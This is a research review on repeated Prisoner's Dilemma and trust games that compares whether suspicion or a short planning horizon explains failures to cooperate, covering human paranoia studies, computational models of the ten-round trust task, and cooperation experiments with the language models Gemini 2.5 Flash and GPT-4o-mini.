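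This is good evidence that beliefs matter when experienced people decide whether to cooperate. It also gives reason to expect some wrong beliefs to survive. Gill and Rosokha found that beliefs grew more accurate over time, but in the other experiment large differences between people remained. Aoyagi and colleagues point out that players rarely encounter the situations that would reveal a partner's strategy. Someone who always defects, for example, never learns how the partner would have responded to a long run of cooperation.

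### Two language models, three different futures

Payne and Alloui-Cros varied the continuation probability in tournaments where language models played one another and ten programmed strategies, such as tit for tat and grim trigger. Each prompt gave the payoffs, up to 20 past moves and the chance that the game would end. T, R, P and S were 5, 3, 1 and 0, as in the experiment by Monoli and colleagues. The table gives the average cooperation rates of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, along with the belief needed at those payoffs.

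| Chance of another round | Belief needed | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6% | 85.2% | 87.6% |
| 75% | 20% | 76.8% | 87.1% |
| 25% | None is enough | 2.2% | 95.7% |

Gemini clearly responded to how long the game was likely to last. At 25%, defecting is the better choice whatever the player believes, so Gemini's near-total defection there is good evidence of planning but no evidence of distrust.

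GPT-4o-mini cooperated most in the games where cooperating made the least sense. In one of these games, it mentioned the 75% chance of the game ending, then chose to cooperate because this "could foster trust". A model can evidently write about the future without giving it much weight. The result also weakens the loss-of-planning explanation's assumption that an agent that stops planning will defect. GPT-4o-mini seems to cooperate by default, and a model like that might keep cooperating even if a long record of defections made it stop planning.

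The difference between 90% and 75% is harder to interpret. Gemini's cooperation fell by 8 points, but Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once. The mix of partners also changed, because strategies that scored well became more common from one phase to the next. In the tournament with the shortest games, only Gemini and a version of tit for tat that opens with a defection remained by the fourth of five phases.

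The models' choices after mutual defection bear more directly on peace offers. At 90%, Gemini cooperated in 8.3% of the rounds that followed a mutual defection, and GPT-4o-mini in 8.9%. At 75%, the figures were 12.2% and 16.0%. A planner facing the same partner should make more offers when the game is likely to last longer, but both models made fewer. However, longer games also leave more room for long runs of defection against partners such as grim trigger, and giving up on those partners is accurate pessimism. To separate poor planning from accurate pessimism, the researchers could compare only the models' responses to the first mutual defection of each game, against the same partner.

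One of Gemini's explanations shows that predicting an opponent's next move isn't enough to decide whether to offer peace. After eight rounds of mutual defection, Gemini considers that its opponent may have "become locked into mutual defection". Such an opponent might well respond to a peace offer. But Gemini reasonably predicts another defection, compares the payoffs for the current round alone, and defects. It doesn't estimate how likely an offer is to work or what success would be worth.

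### Did thinking about the future change the move?

The coded sample of explanations gives some idea of whether what the models wrote affected their choices. At 90%, Gemini cooperated 87% of the time when it mentioned the horizon and 85% when it didn't. At 75%, the figures were 63% and 82%. Thinking about how long the game would last seems to have made Gemini less cooperative when the future was shorter, as one would expect if the thought affected its choice. GPT-4o-mini cooperated slightly more when it mentioned the horizon at both settings.

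A mistake by Gemini is a more convincing example, though only a single case. In a game with a 75% chance of ending after each round, it calculated an average length of four rounds instead of the correct 1.33. It then cooperated, arguing that future cooperation was worth more than a quick gain. If the average had been four rounds, a 20% belief in reciprocity would have been enough to justify cooperating, so the move followed from the error. It was also the only cooperative move in the sample from those games in which Gemini mentioned the horizon.

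The evidence on how the models thought about their opponents is weaker. Payne and Alloui-Cros report that in the shortest games, Gemini formed no view of its opponent in 103 of 147 coded explanations. They take this as a sign of strategic thinking, since an opponent matters less when few rounds are likely to remain. But about three-quarters of moves in such short games are first moves, made before the player has seen the opponent do anything. We would expect about as many such explanations if Gemini had nothing to describe.

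The two language models that did the coding also differed on what counts as forming a view. One counted only an explicit guess, such as that the opponent was playing tit for tat, while the other counted any reasoning based on the opponent's past moves. Asking each player for a probability before it moved would have avoided this problem.

### Asking without disturbing the game

Asking players to predict a partner's next move may make them think more carefully about the partner, and so play differently. Because of this risk, Aoyagi and colleagues divided their experiment into two parts instead of asking for beliefs from the beginning. Dal Bó and Fréchette raise a similar concern about asking people for a complete plan, since people who don't normally think in plans may begin to do so.

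When agents have a long record of defections, the wording of the questions could determine whether the results point to suspicion or loss of planning. Asking "How would your partner respond over the next ten rounds if you cooperated now?" prompts a model to plan, and might restore the forward-looking intent that the experiment is meant to measure. Asking "How likely is your partner to exploit you?" might make the model more suspicious.

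Researchers who study language models can avoid much of this by copying the game at the moment of decision, which isn't possible with people. They can ask the model what it expects in one copy, discard that copy, and let the model move in the other without having seen the question. Repeating the question many times would show how stable the answer is. Tirapongprasert and colleagues used much the same idea when they interrupted reasoning traces, as described earlier.

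The discarded copy still shows only what the model answers when asked, and that answer may have no influence on the move. In people, the link between stated beliefs and choices varies. Aoyagi and colleagues cite one-shot experiments in which most participants chose the best response to their own stated beliefs, and others in which fewer did. They also cite Duffy and colleagues, whose participants played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against robots that they knew were playing grim trigger. Some still failed to choose the best response.

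### Changing trust and the future together

Experimenters can control players' beliefs, instead of asking about them, by announcing how the partner behaves. Suppose a language model can see eighty rounds of defection with an old partner and is now paired with a new one. The experimenter tells it that the new partner is a program, and that a certain percentage of such programs play tit for tat while the rest always defect. The experimenter varies this percentage and the chance of another round.

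The table shows the lowest announced percentage at which each of three invented agents would cooperate, with payoffs of 300, 200, 100 and 0. The planner believes the announcement and values all rounds equally. The suspicious agent plans just as well but halves every percentage it hears. The impatient agent believes the announcement but values each round at 80% of the one before.

| Chance of another round | Planner | Suspicious agent | Impatient agent |
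|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 67% | Never cooperates | Never cooperates |
| 75% | 33% | 67% | 67% |
| 90% | 11% | 22% | 39% |
| 99% | 1% | 2% | 26% |

The suspicious agent and the impatient agent behave identically at 60% and 75%, so an experiment limited to those settings could not distinguish them. At 99%, a suspicious agent that still plans will accept very poor odds for the chance of a hundred good rounds. The impatient agent continues to need good odds, because it values even an endless future at no more than four rounds at full value.

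The 99% that Liu and colleagues used is therefore a good setting for this test, as long as the experimenter also controls or measures what players believe. That setting alone isn't enough, because an agent far more distrustful than the one in the table could also require 26% there. At 90%, however, that agent would never cooperate, while the impatient one would require only 39%. Repeating the test with eighty cooperative rounds in view would then show whether the bad record had made the model more suspicious, more impatient or both.

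## Measuring paranoia and planning horizon in human players

The suspicious and impatient agents in the last table were invented, but researchers have tried to measure suspicion and planning in real people. Psychologists give players a paranoia questionnaire and ask them why a partner acted as it did. Computational neuroscientists use a player's choices to estimate how many rounds ahead the player plans. Each method leaves out most of what the other measures, so neither alone could settle whether suspicion or loss of planning makes players stop cooperating.

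Psychologists define paranoia as an unfounded belief that others intend harm. This differs from the sense used so far, because a player can expect too many defections without thinking the partner means harm.

### Distrust and greed

In *A Paradigm for the Study of Paranoia in the General Population*, Ellett, Allen and colleagues (2013) proposed using the Prisoner's Dilemma to study paranoia. In the first of their three studies, with 175 participants, people who felt more paranoid about their opponent were more likely to compete, the researchers' word for defecting. Paranoia was linked to competing out of distrust but not out of greed. Ellett and colleagues also found that a lasting tendency towards paranoia was linked to distrustful competition only through how players saw this particular opponent.

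Ellett, Wildschut and Chadwick (2023), in *Schizophrenia and Increased Distrust-Based Competitiveness in Interpersonal Interactions*, compared 46 people who had persecutory delusions and a schizophrenia-spectrum diagnosis with 42 people who had no mental health diagnosis. The payoffs were 120 for competing against a cooperator, 90 for mutual cooperation, 60 for mutual competition and 30 for cooperating with a competitor. In the group with delusions 54% competed, compared with 31% in the group without a diagnosis.

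After choosing, participants rated possible reasons for their choice from 1 to 7. Two of the reasons measured distrust, such as "I did not trust the other person", and two measured greed, such as wanting to earn more than the other person. The table shows correlations across both groups.

| | Distrust | Greed |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting tendency towards paranoia | 0.50 | 0.07 |
| Paranoia about this opponent | 0.43 | 0.07 |
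| Choosing to compete | 0.48 | 0.35 |

People competed out of greed or distrust, but only distrust was related to paranoia. Since they gave their reasons after choosing, some may have cited distrust to excuse a greedy move.

The study doesn't separate distrust from a lack of planning. With these payoffs, competing earns 30 more points whatever the opponent does, so distrust shouldn't affect a player who cares only about points in the current round. Distrust matters to players who want to return cooperation or who are thinking about later rounds. The researchers told participants there would be between one and six rounds, although there was only one, because people compete more when they know they will play only once. A short-sighted participant therefore had a reason to compete that a far-sighted one might not have had, and neither the distrust items nor the greed items would detect that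 reason.

*Paranoid thinking and perceived competitive intention* describes a game that removes the usual greedy motive. Two players start with, for example, $0.50 each, and either can attack first. The attacker ends up with $0.40 and the victim with $0.10. Attacking never earns more than being left in peace, so a player who wants only money should attack only out of fear. If attacking first guarantees the $0.40, it is the better choice when the chance of being attacked is above 25%. (A player who would rather finish ahead than earn more might still attack without fear.)

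Paranoid people may also cooperate less for reasons other than fear. *Conflict and cooperation in paranoia* suggests that they may doubt a partner's competence or care more about their own payoff. The Dictator Game rules out fear of exploitation, as it did for language models. *Social Reward, Punishment, and Prosociality in Paranoia* (Raihani, Martinez-Gatell and colleagues, 2020) notes that earlier work found paranoid people less cooperative in that game too. Among the 2,004 participants in the paper's own experiment, those who were more paranoid reported enjoying helpful interactions less and hostile ones more. If that reduces cooperation, guaranteeing that the partner will reciprocate might not fully restore it.

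### Harmful intent and self-interest

Raihani and Bell (2017), in *Paranoia and the social representation of others*, asked people to judge motives directly. They gave 3,229 people a 32-item paranoia questionnaire, and at least five days later 2,397 of them took part in a Dictator Game as either the receiver or an uninvolved observer. The dictator either split $0.50 equally with the receiver or ended up with all of it. Participants rated from 1 to 100 how far the dictator had wanted to earn more, and how far to reduce the receiver's earnings.

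On average they rated self-interest 72.5 and harmful intent 20.5. The next table shows the factor by which the odds of a higher rating changed with each standard deviation increase in paranoia, converted from the published coefficients. A value of 1 means no change. The table includes two later studies from *Paranoia, sensitization and social inference* (Barnby, Deeley and colleagues, 2020), which extended the game to several rounds.

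| Study | Participants | Harmful intent (95% interval) | Self-interest (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raihani and Bell | 2,397 | 1.5 (1.4–1.6) | 0.9 (0.9–1.0) |
| Barnby and colleagues, first study | 812 | 1.4 (1.2–1.7) | 1.0 (0.9–1.1) |
| Barnby and colleagues, second study | 885 | 1.4 (1.2–1.7) | 1.0 (0.8–1.1) |

The effect is moderate, but it is similar in all three samples and specific to harmful intent. A partner's perceived intent affects whether a peace offer seems worth making. In a long game, a partner who defects only to earn more has a reason to accept the offer, but one who wants to do harm may not.

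Observers attributed as much harmful intent as receivers did, even when they were highly paranoid. Raihani and Bell conclude that paranoia involves a negative view of people in general as well as a sense of personal threat. This supports the earlier concern that distrust can carry over to a new partner.

These ratings show how suspicious people are compared with one another, but not whether their suspicions are accurate. The researchers never learned what the dictators intended, and they acknowledge that they can't tell how far participants' suspicions came from a history of real harm. But more paranoid people also attributed more harmful intent to dictators who had shared equally, which is harder to justify from the dictators' behaviour.

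### Six rounds with each dictator

In the experiments by Barnby and colleagues, each participant faced three dictators for six rounds each. One always took half of the participant's 10 pence, one always took all of it, and one was equally likely to do either. Participants rated both motives after every round.

Ratings of harmful intent rose over the rounds with the unfair dictator and fell with the fair one. In the first study, paranoid participants gave a high rating (above 60) sooner with both dictators. With the fair dictator, their ratings also fell more between the first round and the sixth. This last effect was small, and may have occurred because their ratings were higher overall and so had further to fall. Still, paranoid players did respond to good behaviour, so this ordinary kind of paranoia isn't enough to explain why an agent remains pessimistic after a partner has repeatedly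 cooperated.

Participants whose first dictator was more unfair attributed slightly less harmful intent to the fair dictator who came next, by about 4 points out of 100. The fair dictator may have looked better by comparison. This is some evidence against the idea that a partner's bad record makes people suspicious of everyone they meet later, though the records were very short and the participants could lose only pennies.

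In the pooled data, more paranoid participants also made more unfair choices when they later took the dictator's role with a new partner, but their earlier ratings of harmful intent didn't significantly predict those choices. So how hostile a player thinks others are and how selfishly the player then acts need separate measurements. Anxiety also seems to be a poor proxy for suspicion, since neither worry nor anxiety predicted harmful-intent ratings in the second study. This is a reason not to treat anxious wording in a model's explanations as a measure of distrust.

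### A model of the ten-round trust task

*Monte Carlo Planning Method Estimates Planning Horizons during Interactive Social Exchange* (Hula, Montague and Dayan, 2015) measures planning with a mathematical model of a ten-round game. In each round, an investor receives 20 points and sends any part of them to a trustee. The experimenter triples the amount sent, and the trustee decides how much to send back. The trustee sees the investment before deciding, whereas the language models played a simultaneous Trust Game.

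The model starts with what the player wants. Its guilt parameter, α, is 0, 0.4 or 1 and measures how much the player dislikes being ahead:

value of a round = own points − α × lead over the partner

Suppose the investor sends all 20 points, so the trustee holds 60. If the trustee returns half, both players have 30 points, which the trustee values at 30 whatever its α. Keeping everything is worth 60 to a trustee with no guilt, 36 if α is 0.4 and 0 if α is 1. The trustee with an α of 0.4 therefore keeps the money if it considers only the current round, and shares only if it expects sharing to bring larger investments later.

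Players don't know their partner's guilt, so the model starts each player with a weight of 1 on each of the three types. After each of the partner's moves, it adds to each weight the probability that a partner of that type would have made the move. For example, if a trustee returns half, and the three types would do so with probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, the weights become 1.1, 1.3 and 1.6. The player now thinks there is a 40% chance that the trustee is the guiltiest type, up from 33%. Another parameter sets how deeply the player reasons about the partner, such as whether the player realises that the partner is learning about them too.

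The planning horizon, P, is the number of later rounds that the player considers, and can be 0, 2 or 7. The model values each move by adding its value in the current round to the expected value of the next P rounds, given the player's beliefs. Players usually choose the move with the highest value, but sometimes choose a worse one.

To estimate a real player's guilt, reasoning depth and planning horizon, the researchers calculate how probable the player's actual choices would have been under every combination of the three, and keep the combination that makes those choices most probable. Earlier versions of the model could plan only two rounds ahead because the number of possible futures grows so quickly with each round. Hula and colleagues sampled possible futures instead of working through them all.

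In simulated games, a pair of guilty players who looked seven rounds ahead cooperated sooner and earned more than a pair who looked only two rounds ahead. Far-sighted trustees with α at 0.4 sent back generous amounts early on to win the investor's trust, then exploited it. Short-sighted ones tried the same strategy but took the money too soon. A long horizon can therefore produce both cooperation and deception in the same game, and a high cooperation rate alone doesn't show which is occurring.

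### Recovering a known horizon

Researchers need to check that the method can recover known parameters before trusting such estimates. Hula and colleagues simulated 2,025 games and fitted the model to the results. The fitting recovered guilt very reliably but slightly overestimated how deeply trustees reason about their partner.

The method's largest error was underestimating how far ahead some investors planned. When an investor with a horizon of 7 played a trustee with a horizon of 2, the method often estimated the investor's horizon as 2. Planning further ahead gains the investor nothing against such a trustee, so its choices look like those of an investor with a shorter horizon.

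This is a serious problem for the dispute about language models. After eighty rounds of defection, an agent may reasonably conclude that planning for cooperation is useless. Its choices would then reveal little about its planning horizon, just when researchers most want to know whether that horizon has shrunk.

The researchers found the same ambiguity in data from 195 human pairs. Investors seemed to plan less far ahead when their trustee had borderline personality disorder, a condition often marked by unstable relationships and sudden losses of trust, than when their trustee was an anonymous healthy person. But they also seemed to plan less with healthy trustees who matched the clinical group's lower socio-economic status. Hula and colleagues suggest that erratic partners may really have led investors to plan less far ahead, because planning takes effort and no longer improved their results.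 If so, people can lose the intent to plan ahead in response to a partner's behaviour. But the misestimation found in the simulated games could also make investors appear to plan less when their planning had not changed.

### Broken cooperation and irritation

Some of these data come from *The Rupture and Repair of Cooperation in Borderline Personality Disorder* (King-Casas, Sharp and colleagues, 2008). Healthy investors played with 55 trustees who had the disorder or with 38 matched trustees who didn't. In the second half of the game, investors sent considerably less to the trustees with the disorder. King-Casas and colleagues argued that these trustees didn't treat a small investment as a warning, whereas healthy trustees often responded by sending back more than a fair share, which coaxed the investor into trusting them again.

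Brain scans fit that account. *Borderline Personality Disorder: Brain Differences Related to Disruptions in Cooperation in Relationships*, a summary by the US National Institute of Mental Health, reports that low investments produced more activity in the anterior insula of healthy participants. In participants with the disorder, activity there was not directly related to the size of the investment.

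The 2015 approach couldn't fully reproduce these breakdowns. It overestimated investments in trustees with the disorder by about 30% and rarely produced the sudden drops to zero that some investors made. *A model of risk and mental state shifts during social interaction* (Hula, Vilares and colleagues, 2018) therefore added two features, risk aversion and irritability. Risk aversion sets how much investors value the money they keep relative to the money they might get back. With irritability, a disappointing move can change how a player decides.

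An irritated player has a horizon of zero, feels no guilt and disregards everything it has learned about the partner. The model mixes this behaviour with the player's normal behaviour:

probability of a move = (1 − v) × calm probability + v × irritated probability

The weight v starts at 0. It rises by a fixed amount, the player's irritability, whenever the partner does worse than expected, and falls by the same amount when the partner does better, but stays between 0 and 1. A player with an irritability of 0.5 is half irritated after one disappointment and fully irritated after two. In one simulated game, a trustee that recognised the danger after the first disappointment made a generous return and saved the relationship. In another, a trustee that didn't expect irritation did not, and both players earned little for the rest of the game.

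Irritation is hard to classify as either suspicion or loss of planning. An irritated player stops planning, which looks like a loss of forward-looking intent, but it does so because the partner fell short of its expectations. It also stops using its beliefs, so it may defect against someone it would otherwise trust.

Retaliation can also be strategic, where a player punishes a partner to change how the partner plays later. *Self-reported childhood family adversity is linked to an attenuated gain of trust*, which applied the model to adolescents, contrasts this with irritation. A strategic player has no reason to punish in a round they know is the last, because there is no later play to influence, but an irritated player should punish then as much as in any other round.

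The earlier model gave investors' actual choices a typical probability of about 27%, compared with 20% for guessing among the five options. Adding risk aversion raised the model's figure to 38%, and then adding irritability raised it to 43%. The fuller model still fit better after an adjustment for the number of parameters.

But Hula and colleagues admit that seven parameters are a lot to estimate from ten choices. The possible settings give 28,800 combinations for each investor. The researchers report that they could broadly recover the parameters from simulated games. This shows that the method works if people behave as the model describes, but it doesn't show that people behave that way.

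Under the revised model, investors' planning horizons did not differ significantly between groups. But the 2018 data include only the two groups whose investors had both seemed short-sighted before. They leave out the investors who planned further in 2015, who had played anonymous healthy trustees, so the result doesn't show that irritation accounts for the earlier difference.

The 2018 analysis identified a type of trustee who either felt no guilt or didn't expect investors to become irritated. This type made up 60% of trustees with the disorder and 29% of the others. Once the researchers separated trustees by type, the clinical and healthy groups no longer differed in their average investments and returns. The researchers defined the type after looking at the data, so it needs testing on new players.

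### When suspicion looks like a short horizon

Neither version of the model has a parameter for how suspicious a player is at the start. Both begin with equal weights on the partner's guilt types, so the fitting procedure has to account for an initially suspicious player's caution in some other way.

A simplified example shows how this could go wrong. Suppose an investor is deciding whether to send all 20 points in the first round, and thinks the trustee will either return half every time or never return anything. If the trustee reciprocates, the investor gains 10 points in this round and in each of the P later rounds it considers. If the trustee returns nothing, the investor loses 20 points and stops investing. Investing is worthwhile if the chance of reciprocity is above 2/(3 + P).

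| Planning horizon (P) | Chance of reciprocity needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 67% |
| 2 | 40% |
| 7 | 20% |

Now suppose an investor looks seven rounds ahead but keeps its money because it thinks the chance is only 15%. In a model that assumes every investor starts at 33%, a far-sighted investor would invest. A researcher using that model would therefore estimate this investor's horizon as 0 or 2, mistaking its suspicion for a lack of planning.

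In the full model, other parameters could account for the effects of suspicion instead. Risk aversion is an obvious candidate, since an investor who values each point kept at 1.5 points would see no gain even in a certain return of 30. Hula and colleagues treat risk aversion as separate from trust because trust changes as players learn about each other and risk aversion doesn't. That difference wouldn't distinguish risk aversion from distrust that a player brings to the game and never revises.

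The 2015 model also links horizon and belief, because it assumes that players expect their partner to plan as far ahead as they do. A player with a short horizon therefore expects a short-sighted partner, who may exploit them early. Changing P changes both how much the future matters to the player and what the player expects the partner to do.

More rounds don't help when an investor keeps sending nothing, because the trustee has nothing to return. The investor never learns whether they were right, and the researchers never see how they would have responded to a good return. The planning horizon may still measure something real about a person. *Early childhood investment impacts social decision-making four decades later* reports that adults who had received an early-childhood intervention planned further ahead in the trust task. But they could also have started out more trusting, which might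 have appeared as a longer planning horizon in a model with fixed starting beliefs.

### Fitting the model to language-model agents

Abels and colleagues have estimated planning in language models, but they assumed a policy for the partner. The trust-task approach would let beliefs about the partner change with the record. Researchers would have to make several changes to apply it to this dispute.

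Researchers would need to estimate the starting belief instead of fixing it, and check it against what the agent forecasts when asked. They would also have to calculate beliefs using only the rounds the agent can see. A person in a ten-round game may remember every round, but a language model with a history length of 2 sees only the last two. Comparing history lengths without this correction could make a change in evidence look like a change in planning.

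The model would also need a parameter for copying the most common move in the record. A player who copies this way ignores later rounds, so without the parameter the fit might estimate a planning horizon of zero. Researchers could distinguish copying from planning only for the current round by showing players records in which the most common move differs from the one that earns more in that round.

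The choice of partners matters as much as the mathematics, because a far-sighted agent needs a reason to behave differently from a short-sighted one. Some partners should respond to a single friendly move, some should need several, and some should never respond. Before fitting any real data, the researchers should simulate suspicious agents with long horizons and trusting agents with short ones, using the same partners and records. If the method can't tell these agents apart, its estimates for a language model couldn't be used to distinguish suspicion from a short planning horizon.

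The planning horizon would also have to be much longer, because the 2018 version allows planning only four rounds ahead, while players in the memory experiments could expect 99 rounds. Much of the computation in the trust task comes from modelling players who reason about each other's reasoning. Using programmed partners with a few known strategies would avoid most of that computation.

Researchers can give a language model exactly the same record 1,000 times and measure how often it cooperates to within about 3 percentage points. A human investor makes ten choices, each after a different history, and remembers the earlier ones. Repeated sampling would make it far more realistic to estimate several parameters at once for a model than for a person, provided that the records differ enough to separate the parameters' effects.

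An irritability parameter could also be useful, although in a language model it would describe only how moves change after a disappointing result, not an emotion or a clinical condition. To test it, researchers could show an agent sixty cooperative rounds, then two defections, then one more cooperative round. An agent with an irritability of 0.5 should be fully irritated after the two defections and halfway back to normal after the cooperative move. An agent that judges its partner by the whole record should hardly react to the defections or the cooperative move. An agent that thinks its partner has changed strategy might react like the irritable agent, but its forecasts should change along with its moves.
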